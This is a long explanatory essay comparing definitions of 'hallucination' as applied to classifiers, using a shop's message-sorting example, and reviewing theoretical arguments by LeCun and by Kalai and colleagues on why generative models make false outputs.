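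Under this definition, the "account access" label on the summer-job enquiry is a hallucination, because the claim that the message is about account access is false. If a message read only "It still doesn't work", it might be about account access or about something the customer wants to return, so T would be unknown and no label would count as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues treat a made-up population for the fictional country of Freedonia in the same way. Someone who defines hallucination as unsupported assertion would object, since a confident label on "It still doesn't work" is the kind of output they mean by the term.

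Liu and colleagues also write that "we do not call every wrong answer a hallucination", and they reserve the word for errors that come from a mistaken picture of the world. An agent that understands a web page but makes a bad plan has made a planning error, while one that claims to have clicked a button that doesn't exist has hallucinated. This distinction works for agents because they describe the world and act on it. Most classifiers only describe it, so nearly every wrong label is a false claim and meets the formula. An exception is when a clinic flags every scan with at least a 5% chance of showing a tumour. Most of the flagged patients will be healthy, but no one involved believes that those patients have tumours.

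The definition is also harder to apply to probabilities. Liu and colleagues exclude vague claims such as "X is likely true" from it but include "X is 70% likely to be true", because that can be shown false. A classifier's output of 0.7 for "billing" would then count as a claim too, and poor calibration could make it false even when the label is right.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that a hallucination should be defined as a wrong answer given without any expression of uncertainty. They found that only 35% of text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

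A label alone can't show doubt, so by this definition every wrong label from the shop's classifier is a hallucination. If the classifier also returns a probability, someone has to decide how low it must be to count as doubt. Kim and colleagues' method for sorting hallucinations may be more useful to the shop. They reword a question about ten times without adding information. They call the original error a semantic illusion if any version gets the right answer, and a confabulation if every version gets a confident wrong answer. If the classifier labels a complaint about a double charge "returns" but labels a reworded version correctly, more varied training examples might fix the error. No rewording of the summer-job enquiry can produce the right label, because that label isn't on the list.

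### Labels with a true probability of zero

Nueve, Kimpara and colleagues (2024) give the most exact definition for classifiers in *Trading Off Consistency and Dimensionality of Convex Surrogates for the Mode*. They say that a classifier hallucinates when it returns a label whose true probability is zero. A label's true probability is how often it would be correct for inputs identical to the one being classified. If 60% of messages reading "I want my money back" are about billing and 40% are about returns, the label "delivery" would be a hallucination, while "returns" would often be wrong but never a hallucination.

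It may seem odd that a well-trained classifier would ever return an impossible label. The risk comes from a shortcut for long lists. Computing a separate score for every label can be too slow when there are very many of them, so designers sometimes place the labels at points in a space with few dimensions. The network outputs a point in that space, and software returns the nearest label. Nueve and colleagues analyse the case where the labels sit at the corners of a shape and training minimizes the squared distance between the network's point and the correct corner. If label y sits at corner v_y and has true probability p_y, the best possible output is

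φ(p) = Σ p_y v_y

which is the average of the corners, weighted by their true probabilities. A perfectly trained network outputs this average. However, two quite different sets of probabilities can have the same average, and the software that picks the label sees only the average.

The simplest example has four labels at the corners of a square. Put billing at (1, 1), delivery at (−1, −1), returns at (−1, 1) and account access at (1, −1), so that billing is opposite delivery and returns is opposite account access. Suppose one message is equally likely to be about billing or delivery, and another is equally likely to be about returns or account access. The best outputs for them are

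½ (1, 1) + ½ (−1, −1) = (0, 0)

½ (−1, 1) + ½ (1, −1) = (0, 0)

Both messages end up at the centre of the square, equally far from all four corners, so the software needs a fixed rule to break the tie. Whichever label the rule picks has a true probability of zero for one of the two messages. For example, account access is impossible for the first message, and billing is impossible for the second. More training data would not help, because the network's output is already the best possible.

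On the square, this happens only at the exact centre, but on other shapes it can happen over a larger area. Suppose six labels sit at the corners of a regular hexagon, and a message is equally likely to belong to either of two corners that have one other corner between them. The average lies halfway between the two, and the corner between them is the nearest, without a tie, even though its label has a true probability of zero. Nueve and colleagues' formula for where hallucinations can occur gives a smaller hexagon at the centre that covers a third of the whole area.

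They prove that such points always exist when n labels sit at the corners of a shape with fewer than n − 1 dimensions, given squared distance and the nearest-corner rule. For each label, the corners of the other labels span a smaller shape, which gives n smaller shapes. Any d + 1 of these, where d is the number of dimensions, leave out only d + 1 corners between them. That is fewer than n, so they share at least one corner. By Helly's theorem, a standard result in geometry, all n shapes share a point if every d + 1 of them do. Whichever label the software returns at that point, the point is also an average of corners that leaves this label out, so the label is impossible under the probabilities in that average. On the square, the four smaller shapes are triangles, and the centre is the only point all four share.

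The theorem does not apply to an ordinary classifier with a separate score for each label, such as the shop's softmax classifier with its four scores. Four labels need three dimensions, where they can sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid. Each point inside the pyramid is the average for only one set of probabilities. The geometry therefore doesn't force the shop's classifier to return impossible labels, though it may still do so because its training was poor or its data was limited.

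A classifier with too few dimensions may still rarely hallucinate, because the theorem shows only that some probabilities lead to a hallucination, and those probabilities may never occur in practice. If one label always has a true probability above one half, the nearest corner of the square is always the one for that label. Nueve and colleagues prove the same for cubes with any number of dimensions, using a slightly different rule for choosing the corner. For six labels on a hexagon, their guarantee requires a probability above two thirds. They still advise against using such compressed classifiers in medicine or law without human oversight.

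Another of their examples involves no compression and may matter more in practice. Some classifiers attach several labels to one input and are commonly scored by Hamming loss, which counts the labels that are wrongly present or wrongly absent. Suppose that messages of a certain kind always concern exactly two of billing, delivery and returns, with each pair equally common. Each label is then correct two thirds of the time, so a sigmoid classifier that attaches every label above 0.5 would attach all three, a combination that never occurs. This is also the best answer by Hamming loss, because it always contains exactly one mistake, while guessing a pair gives 4/3 mistakes on average. A well-trained classifier can therefore return an impossible combination because that combination scores best on the measure its designers chose. The three medical codes that exist but together describe an accident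 that never happened could arise in this way.

The definition doesn't cover inputs that fit none of the labels, which are the cases most important to the wider view. Nueve and colleagues assume that exactly one label on the list is correct, so that the true probabilities add up to one, but no label is correct for the summer-job enquiry. Adding a "none of these" label would fix this. That label would have a true probability of one, and "account access" would have a true probability of zero and count as a hallucination.

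True probabilities also can't be observed for a single message, and a probability is rarely certain to be exactly zero. Yang and colleagues use a small threshold, ε, instead of zero in their definition of hallucination for generative models. This makes the definition easier to apply, but the choice of threshold also determines how many ordinary errors count as hallucinations.

### A car taken for a truck

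The main objection to this view is that "hallucination" may just be another word for error. In *What Is an AI Hallucination*, Jungco (2024) lists false positives and false negatives as types of hallucination, with examples such as a spam filter that flags an important email and a medical imaging tool that misses a tumour. These two types cover every mistake a yes-or-no classifier can make.

To be useful, the word "hallucination" has to separate some errors from others. Philosophers of perception have long distinguished hallucinations from illusions. *The Problem of Perception* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an illusion as an experience of a real object that appears other than it is, such as a white wall that looks yellow in peculiar lighting. In a hallucination there is no such object, as when someone seems to see a snow-covered churchyard that isn't there.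 Mistaking a car for a truck would be an illusion, and seeing a car on an empty road would be a hallucination. Classifiers may have no experiences, but the same distinction can be drawn for their outputs.

Some computer vision researchers already draw this distinction. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sorts the errors of object detectors into six types according to how far the detector's box overlaps a real object's box, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the overlap with an object of another class is at least 0.5, the detector has found the object but given it the wrong label, which is a classification error. If the overlap with every marked object is 0.1 or less, it is a background error, and Bolya and colleagues use the word "hallucinated" for this type.

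However, the distinction depends on what the annotators marked. Adeniji (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, uses nearly the same thresholds and describes a background error as a detection where no real object exists. When a detector reports a white blood cell as a parasite, the mistake is a classification error if the annotators marked white blood cells too, but a background error if they marked only parasites, even though a cell is plainly there. The same problem arises with a camel when the list of labels doesn't include camels.

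The table compares how the definitions treat three mistakes by a detector whose labels include "car", "truck" and "horse" but not "camel".

| Definition | Car labelled "truck" | Camel labelled "horse" | "Truck" on an empty road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: no object is there | no | no | yes |
| Bolya and colleagues: background error | no | yes, if nobody marked the camel | yes |
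| Wu and colleagues: confident prediction where no label fits | no | yes | yes |
| Kayhan and colleagues: reported object is absent | unclear | unclear | yes |
| Hintsanen: treated as supported on weak evidence | if the evidence is weak | if the evidence is weak | yes |
| Nueve and colleagues: true probability is zero | if the picture rules out a truck | only with a "none" label | only with a "none" label |
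| Kim and colleagues: wrong and no doubt expressed | yes | yes | yes |
| Liu and colleagues: at least one false claim | yes | yes | yes |
| *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*: not supported by the image | yes | yes | yes |

Kayhan and colleagues' definition is unclear when a car is labelled as a truck, because the truck is literally an absent object. This problem seldom arises with bicycle parts, since few people or programs would mistake a bell for a wheel.

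The definitions in the last three rows do little to separate hallucination from ordinary error when the output is a bare label. They were written for models that produce sentences, where a reader can tell a confident claim from a hedged one and a false detail from a bad plan. The philosophical definition separates hallucination from other errors, but it excludes the case that makes the view attractive. The shop's classifier labels whole messages, so there is always a real object to label. By that definition, the summer-job enquiry is a real object that appears other than it is, so the wrong label is an illusion rather than a hallucination.

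A definition based on support is the most likely to cover the enquiry without covering every error. It would exclude a car labelled "truck" because it closely resembles one, since the picture gives good grounds for the wrong label. It would include a lucky guess, where the label is correct but the input doesn't support it. Applying the definition requires finding out what the classifier was responding to. One way is to remove the car from the picture and run the classifier again. If it no longer outputs "truck", it was probably responding to the car and misclassified it. If it still outputs "truck", the label must come from something else, such as the road.

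## The view that classifier errors should not be called hallucinations

People who object to calling classifier errors "hallucinations" accept that classifiers sometimes give confident labels with no basis in the input. They object partly because more exact names exist and partly because the word suggests a mind that perceives things.

### Existing names and their repairs

A false positive for "billing" is a message about something else that gets the billing label, and a false negative is a billing message that gets another label. If the online shop's billing team receives too many messages about other things, the shop can raise the probability required to send a message to that team, although more billing messages will then go elsewhere. The shop can correct poor calibration by adjusting the probabilities to match results on labelled messages, often without retraining the network. If the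 shop starts selling furniture and customers ask about assembly, the messages no longer resemble the training data (a distribution shift), and the shop needs new examples and probably a new label.

These names come with measurements that don't depend on anyone's view of hallucination. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, point out that the US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices with AI does not use the word "hallucination". It recommends standard measures such as likelihood ratios. For the shop's billing label, the positive likelihood ratio is

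LR+ = P("billing" | message is about billing) / P("billing" | message is about something else)

If the classifier labels 80% of billing messages and 5% of other messages as billing, the ratio of the two rates is 16. If a quarter of all messages concern billing, about 84% of those labelled as billing are labelled correctly. Wrong labels lower both figures, whether or not they are called hallucinations.

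Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo make a similar case about language models. According to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, they suggest labels such as "non sequitur" and "hasty generalization", and expect more specific names to help researchers find the mechanism behind an error. "Hasty generalization" would describe a classifier that has seen three complaints about one courier and applies the label "delivery" to every message naming that courier.

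### Two false positives

Suppose a customer writes, "I sent the kettle back three weeks ago and I still haven't seen my money." The classifier labels this "returns" with a probability of 0.9, but the shop's billing team handles late refunds. Another customer accidentally sends a blank message. BERT adds markers to the start and end of every text, so the encoder still has something to turn into a vector, and the classifier again gives the label "returns" with a probability of 0.9.

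Both mistakes count as false positives for "returns" in the shop's records, but that term alone doesn't show how to fix them. The kettle message contains good grounds for the label, and more examples of late refunds might fix that error. The blank message contains no grounds for any label, and a line of code that rejects blank messages would fix the problem.

The term "miscalibration" does not single out errors on blank messages either. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 to 1,000 labels, of which 900 are correct. It is perfectly calibrated at that level, even if the 100 mistakes include all ten blank messages.

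Those who call the second error a hallucination argue that the word highlights its similarity to a chatbot's invented court case, since both are confident outputs without evidence. Using the same word might lead someone who has learned to ask what supports a chatbot's answer to ask the same about a label.

The older vocabulary can separate the two errors if used with a little more care. The kettle message is a false positive for "returns" and a false negative for "billing". The blank message is only a false positive, because no label on the list was right. Searching for false positives without a matching false negative would find both the blank message and the summer-job enquiry, provided someone had marked them as fitting no label.

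But counting errors misses labels that are right by luck, such as "returns" for the blank message if the customer had meant to write about returning a toaster. Missing support therefore deserves a name of its own, alongside the names for errors. "Unsupported label" would work just as well as "hallucination", though, and wouldn't suggest that the classifier sees things that aren't there.

### Perception, memory and indifference to truth

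In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue that "hallucination" misdescribes language models, which have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for false details that a person produces without realizing they are false, for example in dementia. They admit that fewer people know this word.

The objection to "hallucination" also applies to classifiers, but the proposed replacement, "confabulation", suits them poorly. Confabulation involves narrative details and mistaken reconstruction from memory, and a one-word label has no narrative. "Hallucination" is arguably the closer metaphor for an object detector that reports a truck on an empty road, since only the experience of seeing one is missing.

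Replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" would not remove the need for a definition, because "confabulation" also has conflicting technical meanings. Xia and colleagues describe one meaning as a wrong output that is also arbitrary, changing between runs on the same input because of something irrelevant such as a random seed. The shop's classifier always gives the same label for the same message, so its errors could not be confabulations in this sense. Kim and colleagues use the word for a confident wrong answer that persists through every rewording of a question, which a classifier could easily produce. In an exchange of letters covered by AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, one correspondent describes confabulations as fabricated but usually logical statements, such as references to papers that do not exist.

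In the United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (2025), Tshilidzi Marwala argues that the word makes a technical fault seem mysterious, misleads the public and shifts blame from developers to the AI. Marwala calls the fault a "prediction error", which accurately describes a wrong label but doesn't distinguish the kettle message from the blank message. Marwala attributes the fault partly to a design that always gives an answer and has no built-in "I don't know" option. The article is about language models, but this description exactly fits a softmax classifier with no "none of these" label.

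In Northeastern Global News' *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they 'hallucinate'?*, Usama Fayyad, who criticizes the term, compares chatbots' mistakes to errors in forecasts, which people expect and allow for. The comparison suits classifiers even better, since many of them return probabilities. It works less well for the blank message, because a forecaster with no data would not normally predict a 90% chance of rain.

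Another proposed replacement is "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. On this account, a chatbot's true statements are bullshit too, because the same process produces them and its false ones. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept does not apply to a system that isn't an agent. The term is also harder to apply to a classifier, because training on labelled examples directly raises the probability of the correct label. Still, that training may provide no basis for choosing any particular label for a blank message.

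*'AI lost the prompt!'* (Ariso and Bannister, 2025) separates errors from irregularities in Ludwig Wittgenstein's sense. Users can understand an error, but they find an irregularity incomprehensible because it violates certainties that meaningful language depends on. The paper sets out criteria for new terms that would cover both, rather than simply replacing "hallucination" with these two words, and does not claim to settle which term is best.

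A label such as "returns" always makes sense by itself, but its connection to the input can be incomprehensible. A clerk can see why the classifier sent the kettle message to the returns team, but would find nothing in the blank message to explain its label. This extends the distinction beyond the AI outputs that Ariso and Bannister discuss. It also depends on how well the person judging the error understands classifiers, and an engineer might find the error on the blank message comprehensible.

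Another objection is ethical. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) argue in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"* that the word can stigmatize people who experience hallucinations, and they suggest "AI misinformation" instead. If they are right about the stigma, the objection applies to classifiers as much as to chatbots, since it doesn't depend on how a system works. But "AI misinformation" is no more precise, because any false label could count as misinformation.

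Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, ask what anyone would lose by giving up mental metaphors for chatbot mistakes altogether. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* offers one possible answer. It describes the resemblance to human symptoms as superficial but suggests that psychiatric theories and treatments could still guide ways to reduce AI errors. This defence is about language models that fill gaps, so extending it to classifiers would need separate evidence.

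### Official definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "confabulation" in its guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), and defines it as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. The definition also includes generated outputs that diverge from the input or contradict earlier statements. A footnote records the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to AI.

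The words "confidently stated but erroneous" could describe a wrong label with a probability of 0.9. But the guidance doesn't cover the shop's encoder. It applies only to generative AI, by which it generally means generative foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks). If the shop sorted its messages with a generative foundation model, the guidance would apply even if software restricted the output to the same four labels.

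In a draft addition to their AI vocabulary, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) instead define a generative AI system by its purpose of generating new content. They note that language models can also classify, and that uses of a foundation model need not involve generative AI. Under this definition, a language model that only sorts messages might not count as part of a generative system. They say that looking up relevant documents helps reduce hallucinations, but they do not include "hallucination" among the new terms they define.

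NIST's guidance is voluntary, and the shop could still use the broader framework behind it, which covers AI in general. NIST is revising that framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. A binding rule with the same limits would matter more. Suppose the shop ran an encoder and a language model side by side, and both sent the blank message to the returns team. A confabulation rule with NIST's scope would cover only the language model's error, even though the encoder made the same one. The shop could escape the rule by switching to the encoder, without improving its results. There may be good reasons to regulate generative systems separately, since they can also invent court cases, but doing so would not guarantee fewer unsupported labels.

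### What "hallucination-free" tells a buyer

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal research tools marketed as avoiding hallucinations. They found that marketing materials often left the word undefined. They counted any response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. On more than 200 legal questions, the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that these results appear to come from older versions of the products.

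The test still shows how much a promise depends on its wording. One advertised promise was "hallucination-free" legal citations. In one answer, the LexisNexis tool relied on the abortion standard from *Casey*, a real case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer who checked only whether the case existed would have found no problem. Similarly, a buyer of a classifier could overlook wrong labels if "hallucination-free" meant only that every label is on the list of allowed labels.

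A stated rate can be just as unclear. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' records for hospitals. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which Texas considered "likely inaccurate". The settlement requires the company to explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it denies wrongdoing and stands by its rate.

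Such a rate is also hard to verify. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding no severe hallucinations in n randomly chosen summaries would be

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

which falls to 5% only when n is about 300,000. An auditor would therefore need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a single case to be reasonably confident that the rate was lower. Before starting, the auditor would need to know which errors count as severe.

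A precise definition can also exclude errors that matter. Xia and colleagues limit "hallucination" in medical images to realistic but false abnormalities that AI adds. They call the erasure of a real lesion an illusion, though they acknowledge that such errors are clinically significant. They suggest that measures of hallucination could help set minimum standards for AI image processing. Software that never added a tumour but sometimes removed one would get a perfect score under a standard based only on hallucinations. Buyers of any such system, including a classifier, need separate figures for false positives and false negatives.

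### What evidence could settle

Two people can agree that the message was blank, that the classifier gave "returns" a probability of 0.9 and that the label had no support, yet disagree about whether to call this a hallucination. No experiment will resolve their dispute because it is about what the word means.

However, some of the reasons people give for their choice of word are factual. NIST describes confabulation as a natural result of how generative models work, because they approximate the statistical distribution of their training data. If generation is the cause, systems that only classify should be less prone to unsupported outputs on the same task. Experiments can test this. They can also measure how often classifiers confidently label blank or irrelevant inputs, and check whether the probabilities fall when the evidence is removed.

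Another factual question is whether the same fixes work for both chatbots and classifiers. If training a chatbot to admit ignorance and training a classifier to abstain turn out to rely on similar methods, a shared word would help engineers find those methods, which is the kind of justification Pantsar and Fabry ask of a metaphor. But if blank messages need an input check and invented court cases need a search of legal records, more specific names will be more useful to engineers.

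## Whether generation is the source of false outputs: the theoretical arguments

If false outputs come from producing text piece by piece, a classifier that returns a single label should largely escape them. The best-known argument that they do come from there is Yann LeCun's. LeCun (2023), a computer scientist at New York University, put it on a slide at MIT, and LeCun (2024) used the same slide at Harvard. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the reply outside the set of correct answers. The probability that a reply of n tokens is correct is then

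P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of an error at each token, e, is 1%, the chance that a 100-token reply is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 1,000 tokens, only about one reply in 23,000 would be correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct reply halves about every 70 tokens when e is 1%, and about every 700 tokens when e is 0.1%. LeCun concludes in his slides that autoregressive language models "are doomed" without a major redesign.

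A classifier that returns one label has n = 1, so its chance of being correct is 1 − e, which can still be low. For the blank message that the online shop's classifier labelled "returns", no label is right, so e is 1. The formula explains why long outputs might fail more often than short ones, but not why a single choice is wrong.

The chance of error also compounds in classification. A classifier that sorts 100 messages, with a 1% chance of error on each, has the same 37% chance of getting them all right. But one misclassified message doesn't affect the others, while one wrong token in a reply can spoil the whole answer, and the decoder then continues from it.

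### Independent errors and recovery

In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun (2025) added "assuming independence of errors" to the slide. He had already called this "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) provides evidence against the assumption, finding that errors in generated text grow faster than linearly with its length because a decoder trained on correct text has to continue from its own mistakes.

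When errors cluster in this way, more replies have none. Suppose 100 replies of 100 tokens each contain 100 errors in total, or 1% of tokens. If the errors are independent, about 37 replies have none. If they are instead concentrated in ten replies, with ten errors each, the other 90 have none.

Strictly speaking, the formula does not need independence. It is exact if e is the chance that a token goes wrong when everything before it was right, and if that chance stays the same throughout the reply. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the second condition. On its account, a reply contains a few key tokens at which the model could easily go wrong, while grammar and context almost determine the rest. With k key tokens, the probability becomes

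P(correct) = (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for all others. Suppose a 100-token reply has ten key tokens with an error rate of 10% and no errors elsewhere. The average rate is still 1%, and the chance of a correct reply is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, slightly worse than before. But if a 1,000-token reply also has only ten key tokens, its chance is 35% too, rather than one in 23,000. What matters is then the number of difficult choices, and a classifier's single label can be a difficult choice.

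The formula also assumes that a reply never recovers from an error, although *Beyond Exponential Decay* notes that language models routinely correct themselves partway through. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with one in which a reply that has gone wrong has some chance of getting back on track at each step. If the chance of going wrong is 1% per token and the chance of recovering is 10%, the share of replies on track settles at

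0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

and stays there however long the replies become. Recovery seems especially likely when a program such as Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, rejects a bad step and the model tries again. Miranda proposes this as an experiment and gives no measurements, so the 10% here is only an illustration.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) contains a newer theorem about compounding errors, which again assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake. The theorem is meant to cover code judged by whether it passes tests, but the assumption looks doubtful there, because a program can set a value wrongly on one line, correct it on the next and still pass. The assumption is more reasonable for the online shop if its software acts on the first label in a reply, because a decoder that writes "account access, sorry, billing" would then have made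 its correction too late.

In the same interview, Lex Fridman asked LeCun whether the truths in the training data might pull a model back towards correct answers. LeCun replied that further training could cover perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that a prompt unlike anything in training could still produce "complete nonsense". Unfamiliar input is a different explanation from compounding errors, and it applies equally to classifiers, as the summer-job enquiry shows.

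LeCun's preferred alternative is a network that outputs a single number, which is zero if an answer suits the question and large if it does not. The system would search for an answer with a low number, so the accuracy of the network's scores would limit the quality of its answers.

### From judging texts to generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors in generation have the same causes as errors in judgement. Their proof concerns base models, which are language models that have learned to match the patterns of a large body of text (pretraining) but that companies have not yet trained to be useful assistants.

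Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. They assume the training text is all valid, so the model cannot have copied its errors from it. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates is in E.

They then define a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid texts, which appear in the same proportions as in the training distribution. The other half are errors picked at random, each with the same chance. A language model can do this task because it assigns a probability to every text. It accepts a text as valid if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. The share of test items it gets wrong is err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues prove that

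err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ (delta) measures one kind of miscalibration. δ is the gap between how often the model generates texts it would accept and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

The proof has separate cases for the two ways to fail the Is-It-Valid test. Each error the model accepts as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share.

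Suppose the model rejects valid texts that make up 10% of the test. These texts make up 20% of the training distribution, because only half of the test consists of valid texts. Unless δ is large, texts the model would reject also make up about 20% of what it generates. Little of that 20% can be valid, because it includes at most |V| valid texts, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

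### Birthdays

Suppose a model has to give the birthday of someone whom the training data never mentions. Ignoring leap years, one date is right and 364 are wrong. With nothing to go on, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date. It is wrong about the right date, which makes up half of the test, and correct about the others, so err_iiv is ½. As it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is

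err ≥ 2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.997

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 0.997.

Models do know some birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) had already shown that the number of hallucinations to expect can be estimated from the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. A naturalist who has seen many species only once can likewise infer that many others remain unseen. If 20% of the birthday examples in the training data give a birthday that is mentioned nowhere else in the data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

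The exact guarantee is lower for small amounts of data because it subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, along with two terms that are usually small. The 20% falls to about 8% with a million examples and to about 19% with a billion.

The same thing happens without generation. If names carry no information about birth months, a classifier that had to predict a customer's birth month from their name alone, with one label per month, would be wrong about 11 times in 12. However, this result concerns arbitrary facts, which have no pattern to learn. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that appear repeatedly, or on systematic ones such as arithmetic. Sorting messages is more like the systematic case, because a word such as "refund" is a clue to the right label even in a message the classifier has never seen.

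### True-or-false and multiple-choice questions

The bound works for birthdays because there are so many wrong dates. A true-or-false question has one right answer and one wrong one, so the threshold 1/|E| is 1. No probability can be above 1, which means that the model rejects both answers. Then err_iiv is ½ and δ is zero, whatever the model has learned, and the bound becomes

err ≥ 2 × ½ − 1/1 − 0 = 0

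Every error rate is at least zero, so this tells us nothing.

For questions with a fixed list of answers, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem. If each question has C choices, exactly one of them is right and "I don't know" is not an option, then

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt(G)

G is the set of all classifiers made by taking a model of a given type and accepting answers above some threshold. opt(G) is the lowest error rate that any of them achieves on the Is-It-Valid task. If there are four choices and opt(G) is 0.2, the model must answer at least 2 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 30% of the questions wrongly. With two choices the minimum is 20%, so this theorem does apply to true-or-false questions.

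One of their examples uses a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. The model must choose "her mind" or "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Both times its only input is "out of", so opt(G) is ½ and the model must be wrong at least half the time. A classifier with two labels and the same two words as input would do no better.

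The theorem doesn't apply directly to ordinary classifiers, because its proof assumes a system that picks its answer at random according to the probabilities, whereas the shop's classifier always returns the most probable label. Suppose that for one message the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one 0.40, and for another it gives the right label 0.35 and no wrong label more than 0.25. Picking at random would produce a wrong label 60% of the time on average. Returning the top label is right both times, even though no single probability threshold accepts both right labels and rejects all the wrong ones. To apply the theorem to such a classifier, one has to treat each label it returns as having a probability of one.

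### What the proof means for classifiers

Kalai and colleagues describe generating valid texts as harder, in some sense, than judging whether texts are valid. Generation can add errors of its own. For example, a model might give one valid text a probability of 0.5 and each of 1,000 errors a probability of 0.0005. Only the valid text is above the threshold of 0.001, so the model passes the Is-It-Valid test perfectly. But half of the texts it generates are errors, because the errors' small probabilities add up to 0.5. Always returning the most probable text would avoid them all. LeCun is therefore right that generation can make things worse, although the cause here is random selection from a long list rather than the number of steps.

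The proof shows that a weak model or missing knowledge can cause errors in both generation and classification, so removing generation would not remove those causes. It does not show that every classifier hallucinates. Where valid and invalid texts are easy to tell apart, err_iiv is close to zero and the bound disappears, which is why language models rarely make spelling mistakes.

The proof also covers any model that learns a probability distribution over texts, whether or not it predicts the next word. Kalai and colleagues write that, statistically, producing one word at a time matters no more for a language model than it does for a human speaker. But OpenAI's post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, has a heading that traces hallucinations to next-word prediction. The theorem gives no reason to think a different training method would solve the problem, though someone who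 had read only the post might expect it to.

A system that can abstain may escape the bound. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, though its δ is large because its outputs no longer resemble the training text. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero, although most current tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

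A "none of these" label would similarly let the shop's classifier avoid a false output. Without one, the summer-job enquiry has no correct label, so it falls outside the theorem, which assumes that every question has at least one valid answer.

### Criticisms of the proof

The bound allows a model to make fewer errors if its δ is large, so deliberate miscalibration might reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining normally keeps δ small. If the model generated acceptable texts too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements.

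According to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Miao and Kearns tested the idea by repeating selected facts in the training data. This made a model overconfident about those facts and reduced hallucinations by up to 40%. But the paper also found that privacy-protecting training methods made models less calibrated and more likely to hallucinate. Miscalibration therefore helps only if it moves probability towards true statements.

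Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and they show that such a model will, with high probability, hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated. They also show that more training data alone does not eliminate hallucination as long as the model innovates.

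Their result depends on a narrow definition of a fact as anything that can occur in the source of the training data. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The framework also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, which is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for the shop's messages. Almost every message is new, so almost every label is in a sense an unseen statement, but the wording usually makes one label much more likely than the others.

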